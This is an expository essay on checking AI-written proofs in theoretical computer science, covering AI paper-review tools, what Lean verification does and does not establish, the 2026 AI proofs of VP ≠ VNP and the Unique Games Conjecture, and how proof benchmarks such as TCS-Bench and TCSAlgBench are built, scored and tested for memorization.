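A rubric for a reduction could name the solutions that a careless proof overlooks. For the reduction from Independent Set to Induced Matching, it might require the backward direction to produce k different vertices even when the matching consists of edges between pairs. A grader with that instruction would check the step missing from o1's answer. But whoever writes the rubric has to know about such solutions beforehand. For a known theorem, the reference proof may cover them, but a new construction can introduce others.

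### Reviewing papers by human theorists

Model graders have also found errors that human experts missed, such as the flaw in the cryptography preprint that Woodruff and colleagues describe. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested PAT, a system for finding such errors in whole papers. PAT divides a paper into sections by theme and assigns more computation to the harder ones. Separate agents then examine each section, with the full paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates, and searches the web to check that cited papers and theorems exist.

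The test used 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT found 26 (89.7%). A language model decided whether each report had identified the known error, and one of the researchers checked every decision. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, but PAT refuted it with a concrete counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

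The result shows that a model can find most of the serious errors in published work with enough effort. The result does not include a false alarm rate. The errors had already led to public corrections or retractions, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training.

Simply repeating a single call would produce too many false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten possible problems per call and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Ten calls yield about 100 reports, which a human has to sort through to find perhaps one that matters.

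Theoretical computer scientists tried an earlier version of PAT before the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. Woodruff's guest post announcing the trial, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, explained that participation was optional and that the programme committee would not see the reports. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the submitted papers were opted in.

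Of the 124 authors who answered a survey, 97% would use the tool again. About 14 of them (11.6%) said it had found a significant gap in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author said a critical bug had "evaded us for months" and that fixing it required changing or adding seven to eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues point out that referees rarely check STOC submissions in full, so many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed. In a similar trial at ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents reported such gaps.

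Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents considered the tool's feedback mostly or entirely factual. Common complaints included misread PDF files and claims of errors in correct proofs. Google's researchers ran both the tool and the survey, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

These authors knew their own proofs and could dismiss mistaken objections, so false alarms caused them little trouble. On a benchmark, nobody answers the grader's objections, so a correct proof fails if the grader mistakenly objects to it.

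## Formal proof, and whether the formal statement says the right thing

To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the whole proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows from fixed rules of logic. Checking the steps takes no human judgment, so neither good writing nor a misreading can affect the result. But someone still has to decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the informal one. This is often more difficult for hardness proofs than for other mathematics, because a claim of NP-hardness involves machines, running times and encodings, and most write-ups leave all three implicit.

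### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks each proof. Everything else, including any language model that writes the code, only proposes proofs, so a model can find its proof by any method, however unreliable. But as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, Lean requires every step, including the many obvious ones that a proof for human readers skips, and a proof can build only on the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized.

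The usual reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover shows what this strictness catches. Given a graph with n vertices and a number k, it swaps edges and non-edges and sets the maximum vertex cover size to n − k. Few human readers would object. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 4 equals 0. If the graph is a triangle and k = 4, there is no clique of four vertices, but the constructed graph has no edges, so the empty set is a vertex cover of size 0 and a no-instance has become a yes-instance. Lean will not accept the backward direction of the proof, from vertex cover to clique, until the author handles k > n separately.

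When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, so Lean's false acceptance rate for formal theorems is close to zero. We learn very little from a rejection, because the kernel rejects a correct argument with one missing lemma just as it rejects a hopeless one. A failed attempt at formalization is therefore no reason to fail a prose proof.

### Placeholders, axioms and the kernel

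The kernel itself can have soundness bugs, which can let it accept a proof of something false. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims from Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, links to an August 2026 post-mortem on one of these bugs. The usual defence is to check the finished proof with a second, independently written kernel.

Lean also lets authors leave gaps. The command `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. An author can also declare any statement an axiom and use it without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it uses `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other is easy to spot. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research theorems, automates this check by treating warnings as errors and accepting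 a proof only if its axioms are on an approved list.

Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* shows why the list matters. It advertises a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, with no `sorry`, but it adds two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean has confirmed only that the conclusion follows from these axioms as written, and a small misstatement in either could make them strong enough to prove anything. Another Lean project, also without `sorry` in its main chain of proofs, concludes that P = NP. At least one of the two projects must contain an error in something the kernel does not check.

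An unproved premise can also be a hypothesis of the theorem, and then it does not appear in the list of axioms. For example, *P vs NP* (2026), a Lean project, separates P from NP by assuming a premise called R, which it labels as unproved.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows the limits of automatic checks with seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is genuine, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as a prime number. Listing the axioms exposes two of the fakes. Replaying the proof through the kernel exposes a third, which had bypassed the kernel. The other three use altered definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including a second kernel written in Rust. They can be detected only by reading the statement and its definitions.

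A program can help with part of this reading if a trusted person has already written the statement. Submissions to the public leaderboard run by Lean go through a tool called comparator, which checks that the proof establishes exactly the theorem in the original file, using only permitted axioms. This stops a model from changing the theorem unnoticed, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the original statement.

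### NP-hardness as a formal statement

Here is a claim of NP-hardness with nothing left implicit:

> A problem B is NP-hard if, for every problem A in NP, there are a machine M and a polynomial p such that, for every input x, M halts within p(length of x) steps, and its output is a yes-instance of B exactly when x is a yes-instance of A.

A formal hardness claim depends on the definitions of a machine, a step, the class NP, and the encoding of an instance as a string. A small mistake in any of them can produce a theorem that is easy to prove but worthless.

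The most damaging omission is the time bound on the reduction. Without it, the mapping can decide A and output a fixed yes-instance or no-instance of B to match, even if B is trivial to solve. In Lean, a function need not even be computable, so the proof takes only a few lines.

A time bound in the wrong place makes the formal statement just as useless. Every machine that always halts satisfies "for every input x there is a polynomial p such that M halts within p(length of x) steps", because p can be different for each input. The polynomial has to come before the input, as in the definition above.

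One step of the machine may also do too much. If a machine can multiply numbers of any length in a single step, 30 squarings starting from 2 give a number with more than a billion binary digits. With a rich enough set of such operations, a polynomial number of steps can solve every problem in NP, so the "reduction" can solve A outright. Similarly, the standard machine model in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, lets a machine apply any function to its internal state in one step. This is harmless only because the definition of polynomial time requires that state to have finitely many possible values; otherwise the state could hold a whole formula, and one step could decide 3-SAT.

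The way an input is encoded determines what "polynomial in the length of the input" means. Subset Sum, for example, is hard when its numbers are written in binary but easy when they are small. A formal statement of hardness for small numbers must therefore either use an encoding that writes each number a as a string of length a or include an explicit limit on the numbers' size.

A hypothesis can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a theorem claims that a construction preserves the answer on every graph with an odd number of vertices in which each vertex has exactly three edges. No such graph exists, because adding up the edges at each vertex counts every edge twice, so the total must be even, but three times an odd number is odd. The claim is therefore true of any construction. Conditional lower bounds that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis now have the same defect.

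An auditor can look for these faults by proving a few extra facts from the same definitions. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that the theorem is not vacuous. Proving that the composition of two reductions is a reduction tests whether the time bound is defined properly. The auditor can also try to prove that an easy problem, such as recognizing even numbers, is NP-hard. Under the correct definition, such a proof would also prove P = NP, so a short one would expose a flaw in the definition.

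### Earlier formalizations

People formalized complexity theory well before language models could, and much of the effort went into reasoning about running time. In 2021, Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze proved Cook's theorem, that satisfiability is NP-complete, in the proof checker Coq. They used a small functional programming language as their machine model because proving time bounds takes much less work in it than for Turing machines, the standard model of a computer in complexity theory. The textbook theorem uses Turing machines, so deriving it from their result also requires the fact that the two models can simulate each other in polynomial time.

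Frank Balbach published a version in another proof checker, Isabelle, in 2023. He followed a standard textbook and used Turing machines throughout. This makes the statement easier to recognize, but he had to construct a Turing machine that carries out the reduction and prove a bound on its running time, which textbooks usually cover in a sentence.

Katharina Kreuzer and Tobias Nipkow made the opposite choice in 2023, when they formalized reductions to two problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The Closest Vector Problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a target, and the Shortest Vector Problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. They proved in Isabelle that their reduction functions preserve the answer, but left the polynomial time bound out of the formal theorems, which is why the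 title of their paper refers to "reduction functions". Even so, they found and had to correct several problems in the published proofs, although the theorems were true and specialists had been citing them for decades.

As of 2025, Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, defined what it means to compute a function in polynomial time, but it contained a proof of this property for only one function, the identity, which returns its input unchanged. CSLib, a newer Lean library for computer science, lets users count a program's steps by marking them in the code, but the count omits any operation they forget to mark. People proving NP-hardness theorems in Lean have therefore usually had to write many of the definitions themselves, and a reader has to check those too.

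### Stating theorems and proving them

Wang and colleagues measured how well models write formal statements. They chose 143 theorems, each from a different paper at one of four major theory conferences in 2025 or 2026. For each theorem, five specialists, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, prepared a prose version, a formal statement and a complete Lean proof. The proofs average 1,888 lines. The theorems cover 13 areas of theoretical computer science, so the results are not specific to hardness proofs.

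The benchmark splits the work into four tasks and gives the model a human-approved input for each. A language model graded the two prose tasks out of 100. The scores for the two Lean tasks are percentages of theorems, with eight attempts per theorem.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand a short claim into a full theorem in prose | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Translate the prose theorem into a formal statement | 10.5 | 11.2 |
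| Sketch a proof in prose | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Prove the formal statement in Lean | 26.6 | 28.7 |

Claude Opus 5 wrote acceptable formal statements of 16 theorems and proved 41 theorems that people had formally stated for it. Wang and colleagues conclude that translating theorems into formal statements is the main bottleneck. They may be right, but the two numbers come from different tests, and the test for statements is much harder to pass.

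To compare a model's statement C with the reference statement R, a program searches for a Lean proof that R implies C and another that C implies R. It accepts C only if it finds both. Suppose R is about all graphs and C is only about connected ones. Then R implies C, but the program should find no proof that C implies R. If C instead claims more than R, the program finds a proof that C implies R but none that R implies C.

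A failed search doesn't show that the statements differ. One statement might define polynomial time with Turing machines and the other with a programming language. They would be equivalent, but the proof could take thousands of lines, far more than an automatic search can find. The model would then fail the test despite choosing reasonable definitions. The 11.2% is best read as a minimum, and the paper doesn't estimate how many faithful statements the test rejected.

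In principle, the test can also be too lenient. Any two theorems imply each other, since we can prove either one without using the other. A powerful enough search could therefore prove R from scratch and accept "2 + 2 = 4" as equivalent to it. The test works because the search is too weak to prove a research theorem. With proofs of this length, such a false acceptance is unlikely for now, but replacing the search with a frontier model to reduce false rejections would make it much more likely.

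Models can do better than these low scores when they have more time and help. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 26.6% of the statements on its own. During the benchmark's preparation, the same model drafted proofs for all 143 with the help of the original paper, a plan that divided the proof into small lemmas, and corrections from experts. By November, newer models were writing Lean proofs of major open conjectures.

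In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol invent its own theorems. Only six of the 64 passed both expert review and formal verification, but the model proved a much larger share of the theorems that the experts approved than it had of those in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily prove claims that fit its own line of reasoning. This is harmless when the theorem is new, but when the theorem is someone else's, it is a reason not to let the model that will write the proof also choose the formal statement, because it may choose a version that it can prove.

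### OpenAI's ten results

These questions apply to the large AI-written proofs of 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported that in early August an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One result proves that the Closest Vector Problem, which Kreuzer and Nipkow had also studied, remains hard even if the answer may be farther from the target than the closest point is, by a factor that grows polynomially.

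"Polynomially" doesn't specify the exponent, which an auditor would want to see. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev proved in 2004 that, for ordinary distance in n dimensions, no-answers have short certificates as well as yes-answers once the allowed factor reaches about √n. NP-hardness at that factor would imply that every problem in NP has short certificates for its no-answers, which few theorists believe. The exponent in a formal theorem about ordinary distance should therefore be below one half. A specialist can check this in a minute without reading the proof.

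According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's release includes a file that lists twelve main theorems, giving each one's exact name in Lean, its location, and the axioms it uses. This makes it fairly easy to compare the formal and informal claims, because a reader can start with twelve statements instead of 249 pages, though they also need to read the definitions those statements use.

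In the same file, OpenAI set the review status to "agent-reviewed". AI agents had reviewed the work, but peer review had not begun. This hardly matters for the steps of the proofs, because the kernel has checked them. It matters more for the twelve statements, because a model that misunderstands a definition while writing the Lean code may misunderstand it again while reviewing. The same applies to Anthropic's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that other instances of the models that wrote the proof also reviewed it.

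A more thorough procedure is to replay the proof independently through the kernel and audit its statement. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a scale for rating audits of Lean proofs, cites an example of this for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That theorem belongs to number theory, but the procedure does not depend on the subject.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic released its proof that the permanent has no small circuits of additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with 324 Lean files containing about 73,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's proof came 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

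*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, defines the two classes. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, if the number of variables and the degree also grow only polynomially. VNP contains the polynomials you get by summing a polynomial in VP over all ways of setting some of its variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is in VNP, and outside fields of characteristic 2 (number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0) it is one of the hardest polynomials there.

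Anthropic's theorem is that the permanent of an n × n table needs circuits of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. The best known circuits are much larger, with size around 2^n. 凤凰网 notes that in more than forty years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent above the order of n² log n.

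Each bound eventually exceeds any given polynomial, but n may have to be very large. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n^((log n)^(1/3)). It passes n^10 when log n exceeds 1,000, that is, for a table with more than 2^1000 rows. OpenAI's bound passes n^10 when log n exceeds 10,000. The conjecture is about growth as n increases without limit, so this is not a defect, but it means that no numerical experiment could have confirmed the theorem.

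VP ≠ VNP is easier to state formally than an NP-hardness result, because it involves no Turing machines, running times or encodings. A circuit is a finite object, and its size is the number of its operations. Some details still need attention:

- A circuit may reuse intermediate results as often as it likes. If the formal definition forbids this, the theorem covers only a weaker kind of circuit.
- A circuit may use any constants, including negative ones. If the definition allows only positive constants, the theorem is old. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved an exponential lower bound for such circuits in 1982.
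- The bound has to beat every polynomial, not just one fixed polynomial.

The choice of field needs care too. Faisal gives the paper's title as *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, while Aaronson describes the bounds as holding over all fields except those of characteristic 2. These are consistent because in characteristic 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. 凤凰网 explains that separating VP from VNP over those fields requires a different polynomial. An auditor therefore has to check which polynomial the Lean statement uses, since a theorem that the permanent is hard over every field would be false even though VP ≠ VNP is true over every field.

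The auditor needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, not all 73,000 lines. Someone could also try to prove in Lean that the two developments, which come from different companies, define VP and VNP equivalently. This would expose a mistake in the definitions that only one of them contained.

According to Faisal, Anthropic's repository stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Naru News reported that this was still true on November 25. Aaronson still considers the Lean certification well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He is clearly right about the steps, since Kreuzer and Nipkow's corrections show how much human readers can miss. VP ≠ VNP is proved, and the human review still to come serves other purposes.

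One of them is to work out what the theorem implies. Fortnow explains that the counterpart for ordinary AND-OR-NOT circuits would be that no polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² can count the solutions of NP problems. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this counterpart, which is itself weaker than the claim that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. The two kinds of circuit differ considerably. For example, a randomized algorithm can easily test whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, while the similar question for a simple AND-OR-NOT circuit is NP-complete. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%.

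Another purpose is to learn why the proof works. Fortnow and Aaronson both point to diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, one using the rank of a matrix and the other using diagonalization. Aaronson thinks diagonalization should be what lets the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he could not yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization. Lean verifies that the argument succeeds but does not identify the step that gets past a barrier, which is what someone trying to attack P versus NP most needs to know.

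Readers have little time for this work. The day after the two proofs, OpenAI posted another lower bound, establishing that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the fastest possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

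### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

As Le Duc and Liberti warned, a Lean proof does not show that the prose proof it came from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make this case with an example from outside complexity theory, OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, and argue that such a translation may give no confidence in the original text.

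If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds despite the mismatch between the Lean code and the prose. Aaronson expects critics to use small differences of this kind to declare sound results false, and he has little patience for it. But Bastounis and colleagues have a point about the prose, because anyone who learns the method from the paper or reuses one of its lemmas relies on text that the kernel has never checked.

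About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release of October 6 came with some Lean code, Xena reports, and the three that OpenAI withdrew, because of a sign error, had none. This is only weak evidence that Lean protected the others, because if Lean made no difference and the three retractions were independent, all three would still have fallen among the papers without Lean about 17% of the time (0.55³). A better reason to trust the papers with Lean is that Lean's kernel checks signs. Xena adds that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on this release.

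### Reading the Unique Games proof

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists among the results with a Lean formalization. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the version that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz uses, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard when 99% of them can hold at once, if p is a large enough constant.

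If all the equations can hold at once, the problem is easy, because we can set one variable to 0 and work out every variable connected to it. A formal statement with 100% in place of 99% would therefore be false unless P = NP. The statement must also keep p constant, because a Lean version that let p grow with the number of variables would express a weaker theorem. Unlike VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture also needs a full definition of polynomial-time reduction, which is easy to get wrong.

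Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, published her first reactions to OpenAI's paper. She found it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She said it named earlier works without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility results, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what one central gadget guaranteed, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which pieced together the gadget's completeness and soundness claims from all over the paper. Those claims are the forward and backward directions of the reduction, so a grader would have had a hard time finding the proof obligations in the text.

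Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others. She gave two talks on it in Berkeley in late October and announced another for November 4 in Austin, titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". In the abstract, she offers her "mental map of the proof". She sees the main innovation as a new code, which writes a value as a long string so that a few spot checks can detect errors. She calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after the classical Hadamard code, and planned to show how it fits into the reduction before explaining why it is sound.

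Understanding a proof is different from verifying it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a handwritten manuscript by Håstad as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser Michael Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result properly only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Checking a proof in Lean similarly verifies each step, with fewer mistakes than Fortnow would make, but doesn't provide the intuition.

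Models can help explain these proofs. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof, as his co-blogger Bill Gasarch mentions in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Such a rewrite is useful, but OpenAI's Lean file doesn't certify the written argument in either the rewrite or the original paper. An error in the rewrite therefore isn't evidence against the theorem.

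Understanding a proof is useful when people want to reuse its parts. Moshkovitz lists parts that may be useful elsewhere, such as a simple quadratic that behaves like a linear function, and a probability bound that uses harmonic numbers. A researcher could search the Lean code for such lemmas, but would first have to know they were worth looking for.

The theorem itself also has many uses. For over two decades, researchers proved results of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then approximating this problem any better is NP-hard". For example, an algorithm from the 1990s always cuts at least about 87.8% of the largest possible number of edges in Max Cut, which is MAX-k-CUT with two groups. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Earlier unconditional proofs ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or about 94.1%. (Moshkovitz notes that OpenAI also released direct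 hardness proofs for Max Cut and similar problems, which do not go through the conjecture.)

Someone has to check that the hypothesis of each of these conditional results matches the theorem that OpenAI proved, because some reductions start from a variant of the conjecture. Khot and Regev's result on Vertex Cover, for instance, uses a stronger form in which all the equations among most of the variables can be satisfied at once. They proved that this form follows from the original conjecture, so their result now holds unconditionally. A result is still conditional if it assumes a variant that hasn't been shown to follow from the original.

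## Benchmarks built on known theorems

Most proof-writing benchmarks use theorems that researchers have already proved and published. These theorems are almost certainly true, so when a model fails to prove one, the reason is unlikely to be that the statement is false. The published proof also shows roughly how hard the theorem is, and the grader can use it as a reference.

Knowing that a theorem is true and having a published proof of it does not settle whether a new proof is correct. Vertex Cover, for example, has at least two different hardness proofs. One reduces from Independent Set, using the fact that a set of vertices is a vertex cover exactly when no edge joins two vertices outside it. The other reduces from 3-SAT. It makes a pair of joined vertices for each of the n variables, one for the variable and one for its negation, and a triangle for each of the m clauses. It then joins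 each corner of a triangle to the matching literal and asks for a cover of n + 2m vertices. Both proofs are correct, but they share no steps, so a grader cannot check one by looking for the steps of the other.

If a model copies the proof from 3-SAT but writes n + m instead of n + 2m, nearly every sentence matches the reference, but the reduction fails. Every cover needs at least one vertex from each pair and two from each triangle, so the constructed instance is always a no-instance, even when the formula is satisfiable. The same caution applies to FormalTCS, where Wang and colleagues based the reference sketches on the strategies in the source papers.

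### How TCS-Bench hides lemmas

Paparas and colleagues took the 300 tasks in TCS-Bench from 190 papers published between 2020 and 2026 at three leading theory conferences, FOCS, STOC and SODA. A program finds the definitions, lemmas and theorems in each paper's source file. A language model then matches proofs to statements and records which results each proof uses. This gives a dependency graph, with an arrow from A to B if the proof of B uses A. The researchers reject any paper whose graph contains a loop, because they take a loop as a sign that the extraction failed.

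The rank of a statement is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to it. Suppose Theorem T uses Lemma C, which uses Lemmas A and B, and these use only definitions. The definitions have rank 0, A and B have rank 1, C has rank 2 and T has rank 3. To make the easiest version of a task from T, the researchers cut the paper off where T's proof begins, delete all the other proofs, and hide every other statement of rank 3 or higher. The model is given A, B and C and only has to combine them. A harder version also hides C, so the model has to discover and prove it on the way to T.

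This method can produce tasks ranging from a routine exercise to the main result of a paper. But Paparas and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 tasks have hidden lemmas, or how scores change with rank, so a score of 68% could come mostly from easy tasks.

For a reduction, the model's task also depends on where the paper describes the construction. If the description appears in the main text before the theorem, it can remain in the task, and the model only has to prove the two directions. If it appears inside the proof, the model has to invent the construction.

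A published theorem can also become false when it is turned into a benchmark task. A language model fits each task into 10,000 tokens (word fragments) by deleting sections it considers irrelevant and shortening the rest. If it drops a necessary assumption, the task may have no correct proof. Other model calls check for undefined terms and for a mismatch between the statement and the reference proof, but Paparas and colleagues describe no human review of the finished tasks. They call the gap between the best score and 100% "the current frontier of automated mathematical reasoning", but some of that gap may come from faulty tasks and grader errors.

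### How TCSAlgBench hides constructions

Yang and colleagues used only main theorems, one to four from each of 138 papers accepted in 2026 by STOC or COLT, a learning theory conference. They gave the model the definitions it needed to understand each theorem, but none of the paper's lemmas.

A theorem that names an algorithm can still reveal part of its proof. In one source theorem, a particular forecasting algorithm does nearly as well as a rival would if the rival's systematic errors were corrected. Yang and colleagues remove the algorithm's description and restate the theorem to claim only that such an algorithm exists, so the model has to design an algorithm as well as analyse it. NP-hardness theorems need less of this rewriting, because they usually name only the problem and leave the reduction to the proof.

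Rewriting a theorem about a named algorithm as a claim that some algorithm exists can open a loophole. Suppose the original theorem assumes a subroutine with a guaranteed error rate, and the named algorithm runs it only on real data. Since the rewritten theorem doesn't name the algorithm, a prover might run the subroutine on artificial inputs for which the guarantee is unrealistic, and so prove the theorem in an unintended way. The model that rewrites the theorem has to look for such loopholes and, if it finds one, add a clause restricting how the prover may use the subroutine.

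The researchers developed these rules on 21 tasks, then read 40 others and judged them all faithful and self-contained. If those 40 were a random sample, up to about 7% of the tasks could be faulty, at 95% confidence.

### Why the scores differ

The table shows the main results. "One answer" means that the model wrote a proof without outside criticism or a second attempt.

| Benchmark | System | Procedure | Accepted |
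|---|---|---|---|
| TCS-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One answer | 30.3% |
| TCS-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | One answer | 32.8% |
| TCS-Bench | Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | One answer | 52% |
| TCS-Bench | GPT-5.6 Pro | One answer | 68% |
| TCS-Bench | Colosseum, two Gemini models | Search, then a choice between two proofs | 71% |
| TCSAlgBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | One answer | 5.8% |
| TCSAlgBench | Claude Fable 5 | One answer | 6.8% |
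| TCSAlgBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | Discussion with a critic, one run | 18.8% |
| TCSAlgBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | Discussion with a critic, best of five runs | 23.6% |
| TCSAlgBench | GPT-5.5 | Planning, best of five runs | 25.4% |

The score for Opus 5 is misleadingly low because the model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens before answering on 162 of the 300 tasks, and each of these counted as a failure. Its score corresponds to about 98 accepted proofs, or 71% of the 138 tasks it finished. Those were probably the easier ones, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is as good as GPT-5.6 Pro, but it might have scored much higher with a larger token limit.

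The procedure for finding a proof can matter as much as the model. Colosseum, the system described in *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54%. It starts with 32 possible strategies for each theorem, has critics raise objections to them, and repeatedly merges small groups of strategies along with those objections. It plans a proof only once one strategy is concrete enough to divide into sections.

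Colosseum chose between two proofs of each theorem and submitted acceptable proofs for 213 theorems (71%). Paparas and colleagues count 217 theorems with at least one acceptable proof, but Lin and colleagues' figure of 77.3% implies 232. Colosseum therefore failed to submit an acceptable proof it had for either four or 19 theorems.

On TCSAlgBench, GPT-5.5 proved 17 more theorems with planning than with discussion under the same limit on model calls. In a sample of ten tasks, however, planning used about nine million output tokens per run on a theorem, while discussion used about one million.

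GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68% on TCS-Bench with one answer per task. The nearest equivalent on TCSAlgBench is GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8%, so comparing 68% with the 23.6% on TCSAlgBench understates the difference. The difference between the two versions of GPT-5.6 is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The benchmarks also have different tasks and graders. TCS-Bench includes minor lemmas as well as main theorems, supplies many of the intermediate results, and excludes proofs that rely on outside results without restating them. Only TCS-Bench gives its grader a reference proof.

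A newer test, TCSExam, gives some idea of how much the lemmas help. Its 100 tasks include 20 theorems, from papers published between 2023 and 2026, that models must prove in Lean (字母榜, *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气*, 2026). 范's *9个前沿大模型，如何证明人类数学极限？* (2026) reports that when the testers supplied intermediate lemmas and proof ideas, Kimi K3 went from three theorems to seven and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from none to six. These gains of 20 and 30 percentage points suggest that hints explain a good part of the gap between TCS-Bench and TCSAlgBench, though a stronger model might gain more or less from them.

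TCSExam also suggests that the TCSAlgBench scores are out of date. Given only the main theorem, GPT-6 Astra proved 14 of the 20. With so few theorems, its true success rate could be from about 48% to 85%, and the theorems may be easier than those in TCSAlgBench. Still, Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so lenient grading can't explain the result. No one seems to have published TCS-Bench or TCSAlgBench scores for GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

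### Memorization

A published proof may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A memorized proof is as valid as an original one, but contamination makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on a new theorem. Hiding lemmas doesn't prevent this, because the model may have memorized them along with the rest of the paper.

To look for contamination, Yang and colleagues divided their theorems by whether the source paper first appeared online before or after each model's assumed training cutoff. If models were reproducing proofs from their training data, they should do better on the older theorems. The table shows the share of theorems proved in at least one of five discussion runs. "Max", "xhigh" and "high" are settings for how long the model reasons.

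| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 58 of 262 (22.1%) | 36 of 136 (26.5%) | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 53 of 262 (20.2%) | 26 of 136 (19.1%) | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 38 of 188 (20.2%) | 34 of 210 (16.2%) | −4.0 |
| Fable 5, high | 29 of 201 (14.4%) | 33 of 197 (16.8%) | +2.3 |

Seven of the ten model configurations did better on the newer theorems, and the differences ranged from −4.0 to +4.3 points. This is evidence against large-scale recitation. If a model had proved half of the older theorems from memory and 15% of the newer ones by reasoning, the comparison would have shown it clearly.

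A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. For GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −12 to +4 points, so memorization could have added several points to its score on the older theorems. Detecting a five-point effect reliably would require roughly 1,150 theorems on each side of the cutoff, almost six times as many as the whole benchmark contains. The seven results in the same direction add little evidence, because the ten configurations come from only four model families and attempted the same theorems. Yang and colleagues also note that the older and newer theorems may differ in topic and difficulty.

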